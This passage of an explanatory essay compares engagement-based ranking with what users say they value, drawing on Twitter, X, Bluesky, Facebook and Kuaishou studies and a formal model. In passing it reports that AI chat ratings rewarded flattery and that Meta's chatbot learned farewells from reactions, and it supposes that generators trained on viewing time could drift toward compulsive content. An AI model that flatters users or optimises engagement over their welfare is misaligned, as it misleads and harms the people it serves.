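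Compulsive content isn't always bad for the user. If v also rises by 0.4 × p, because the items that are hardest to put down are a little better, the value of a visit climbs from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 9.2 at p = 0.8. Engagement can also mislead without compulsion. Ten padded instructional videos worth 1.5 each get twice the views of five worth 3 each, but leave the user with a net value of 5 instead of 10.

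This is the covariance condition for repeated selection, applied to one user. Selecting for engagement helps only where the content that holds people longer is also the content they value more. The model shows how engagement and value can diverge, but how often they do has to be measured.

### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter (now X) showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Because this chronological feed reflects whom people chose to follow, any difference between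 the two feeds comes from something other than those choices.

Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the writer expressed and those they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the writer was hostile to the other side. The table gives the engagement feed's difference from the chronological feed in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary within the chronological feed.

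| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. Yet the participants only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The engagement feed also made readers feel happier, sadder and more anxious, so it seems to have favoured emotional tweets, especially angry ones. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets' content.

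The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The comparison may also understate the ranking's full effect, because Twitter's ranking had influenced whom people followed and what they wrote over the years, and both shape the chronological feed.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets, choosing the ten that each user said they most wanted to see. This feed was bound to do well on users' wishes, so its effect on the content is more informative. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and it left readers happier.

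But most of the improvement came from showing users fewer tweets from their political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards users' own side, while the share of political tweets attacking their opponents stayed about the same. Compared with the engagement feed, it did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

Earlier research on Facebook had found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism towards people's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If it is, it also belongs to the reflective side of the two-level model, and asking people to think harder about their answers won't remove it.

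The method worked better when the researchers broke ties between tweets that users had rated equally by favoring those that were not hostile to the other side, instead of choosing at random. Hostility fell sharply, and users' exposure to their own side did not increase. But someone had to judge that hostility was undesirable in the feed as a whole, and that judgment did not come from any user's ratings. The pool of tweets was also very small, and engagement-based ranking had selected about half of it. A platform could search far more widely for civil posts from the other side.

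### Experiments on live feeds

Milli and colleagues' survey about tweets took place outside people's normal use of Twitter. Other researchers have since used browser extensions to change live feeds and see how people behave.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A revised version appeared in Science in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers chose eight kinds of harmful political expression, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A language model then scored every political post and flagged those that showed at least four of the eight, and nobody read the posts before the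 system moved them.

After three days without changes, one group saw about 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group for a week, and another saw 23% more. On a 100-point scale, the first group's feelings towards the other party became 2.1 points warmer (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and the second group's became 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger and the second about 5 points more, but these emotional effects had faded by the end of the experiment.

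Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and concluded that any effect was probably small, but their figures are too uncertain to show that it was. In the group with fewer flagged posts, people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. If those differences were real, likes would have fallen by 16% and reshares by 38%, which a platform would notice. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people who saw fewer flagged posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

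A much larger experiment gives a better idea of the downside. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested different rankings of the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months around the same election. Each person got the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets, and a third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

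On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. Daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's normal ranking evidently wasn't maximizing the time these users spent there, so a platform can sometimes improve its feed without losing engagement. But the experiment covered only desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

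A four-question index of users' experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations with the new feeds, a tiny but statistically significant decline. It came mainly from the ranking that added news and one that showed people posts contradicting political stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two alternatives that clearly reduced polarization, so a company that chose its feed by satisfaction surveys alone might reject a change that made its users less hostile to one another. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant decline in users' experiences.

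Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could control the whole ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based one showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the 2024 election and nearly 80% more afterwards. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. A third feed reduced the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

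An A/B test that removes a ranking from existing users can miss effects that the ranking has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 X users to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on well-being. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it did not shift their opinions back. The researchers attribute this to the conservative activists people had started following because of the algorithm and kept following after it was switched off.

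### Surveys as a replacement signal

Some platforms now train their ranking systems on survey answers as well as behaviour. This brings back some human labelling, done by users. Unlike a thumbs-up button, a survey lets the company choose respondents at random.

The main difficulty with surveys is how few answers they collect. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" after about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those requests get a response, which yields less than one answer for every 10,000 views. To keep clicks and viewing time from outweighing the answers, the researchers gave the survey data its own small part of the ranking model.

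Meta asks Facebook users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video in Reels, its short-video feed, matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when earlier rules for guessing users' interests identified a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this figure, called precision, to 63.2%. It also raised accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, from 59.5% to 71.5%.

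| | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of true matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together, these figures imply that users rated about 39% of the videos as matches. Someone who labelled every video a mismatch would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules. The figures describe only those particular rules, so they don't show that viewing time is useless. The survey-trained model takes the main ranking model's predictions of behaviour as its inputs, so engagement data seem to contain a good deal of information about interests when interpreted using survey answers.

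The new model's score is now one of several inputs to the ranking. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings are partly circular evidence of improvement, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same kind of question. The rise in engagement is more independent evidence that users responded well. Still, people can be interested in a video and later regret watching it, and a question about interests wouldn't detect that.

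Kleinberg and colleagues suggest questions that would come closer to measuring regret. A platform could ask users how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they actually stayed. In the numerical example, users of the more compulsive feed wanted 10 items and saw 14, while users of the more interesting feed wanted all 14. A platform could also check whether users value long visits more than short ones. If value rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably good but hard to stop watching.

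Surveys can still mislead a company that trains on them. OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also stated opinions, and they rewarded flattery. A predicted survey answer can also be a weak proxy for a real one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with experts from industry and universities. Five of the seven platforms represented already used surveys about individual items. On one platform, the correlation between predicted and real answers was typically about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in real answers.

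### When engagement agrees with what users want

Companies can collect engagement data on nearly every item they show, at almost no cost. Engagement also predicts whether users choose to come back, which matters to users as well as companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The normal rankings included measures of quality as well as engagement, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement alone.

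Cunningham and colleagues point out that people can game engagement and that a small fraction of users often produces most of it, so a few dishonest accounts may matter even when a rate is measured over millions of people. In 2019, Facebook found that foreign administrators, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups aimed at African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main method, which required no fake clicks, was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement. A random survey is harder to exploit in at least one respect, because nobody outside the company can choose who receives it.

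The best argument for using engagement as a metric is that it often matches survey answers. At Kuaishou, users who said they were satisfied with a video engaged with it more than with the average video, and dissatisfied users engaged less. But Kuaishou surveys only people who have watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so the comparison leaves out everyone who skipped it immediately.

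Clicks also reveal people's main interests fairly well. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 news readers had listed with the categories they clicked on. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked on most was among their listed interests. But the full lists overlapped much less. The median score was 0.20 on a measure that divides the number of shared categories by the number of different categories on the two lists combined. Two lists of three categories with one in common would get that score. The researchers don't treat the listed interests as wrong. A reader may well want news on a subject that didn't occur to them when they filled in a profile.

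Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly as good as maximizing value when none of the content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable. If p is at most a and every item's average value is within b of v₀, the user loses at most

2b × (items seen in the best feed for the user) + a × (v₀ + b) / (1 − a).

With v₀ = 2, a and b both 0.05, and a best visit of ten items, the loss is at most about 1.1 out of a value of roughly 10. If a were 0.8, the limit would be about 9.2, so the guarantee would be almost worthless. A shop that ranks kettles by clicks is probably closer to the first case than a company with an endless video feed is.

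Participants in the Cunningham workshop had often found that engagement and quality moved in opposite directions, especially for political and health content, which fits the Twitter audit. Even where engagement correlates well with quality, the most engaging items can be an exception, so ranking by engagement can lead to overoptimization. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

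Actions that take effort are usually better evidence of what users want than actions that don't. Workshop participants had found that long comments, bookmarks and follows predicted retention better than quick reactions did. But an angry person may also write a long comment, so effort alone doesn't show approval.

Finally, engagement matches quality better over longer periods. Facebook removed some quality measures, including its demotion of clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then exceeded that of a comparison group. Retraining a generator on weekly clicks would miss both delayed effects.

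### When the platform also makes the items

A recommender system can only recommend content that exists. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed that mixes several sources at random has the weighted average of their values of p, q and v. If the most compulsive source has p = 0.6, no mixture can have a higher p. With the earlier values of q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1, a visit to that source lasts 11.5 items and is worth 8.5.

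A generator could remove that limit by producing content that nobody had chosen to make. If training on viewing time led it to content with p = 0.85, visits would last 15.7 items and their value would fall to 4.3. Kleinberg and colleagues hint at this possibility when they compare platforms to a host who can "bioengineer chips", but they were describing selection from a vast supply of existing content. Extending their model to generated content is an inference, and none of the audits or feed experiments described above tested it.

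Generated content need not be worse, even if this inference is right. A generator could also find videos that are more valuable, or that hold a person's real interest for longer, and a generator rewarded for viewing time would favor the longer-holding ones too. Which kind it finds depends partly on which is easiest to produce. Meta's chatbot learned its farewells from heart reactions, which is a small example of the less welcome result.

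People who make posts and videos also respond to engagement, as the reposting pages on Facebook did. But many care about their reputation or their subject too, and each has limited time. These motives and limits keep some variety in what a recommender system can choose from, even when it ranks only by predicted clicks. AI-generated video feeds in which AI also writes the prompts would lose this source of variety unless their designers rewarded something besides engagement.

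Personalized generation could also weaken some existing checks on quality. Several platforms have found that posts that appeal to a wide range of people tend to be better than posts that appeal to only one group. They can't apply this test to a video generated for one viewer. A model that predicts survey answers could, like other reward models, overrate videos unlike those it was trained on.

A company could test the inference by adding generated videos to the feeds of randomly chosen users and ranking everyone's feed with the same engagement model. It would then ask users in both groups how long they had meant to stay. If those shown generated videos stayed longer and exceeded their intended time by more than the other users did, the extra engagement would probably have come from impulse.
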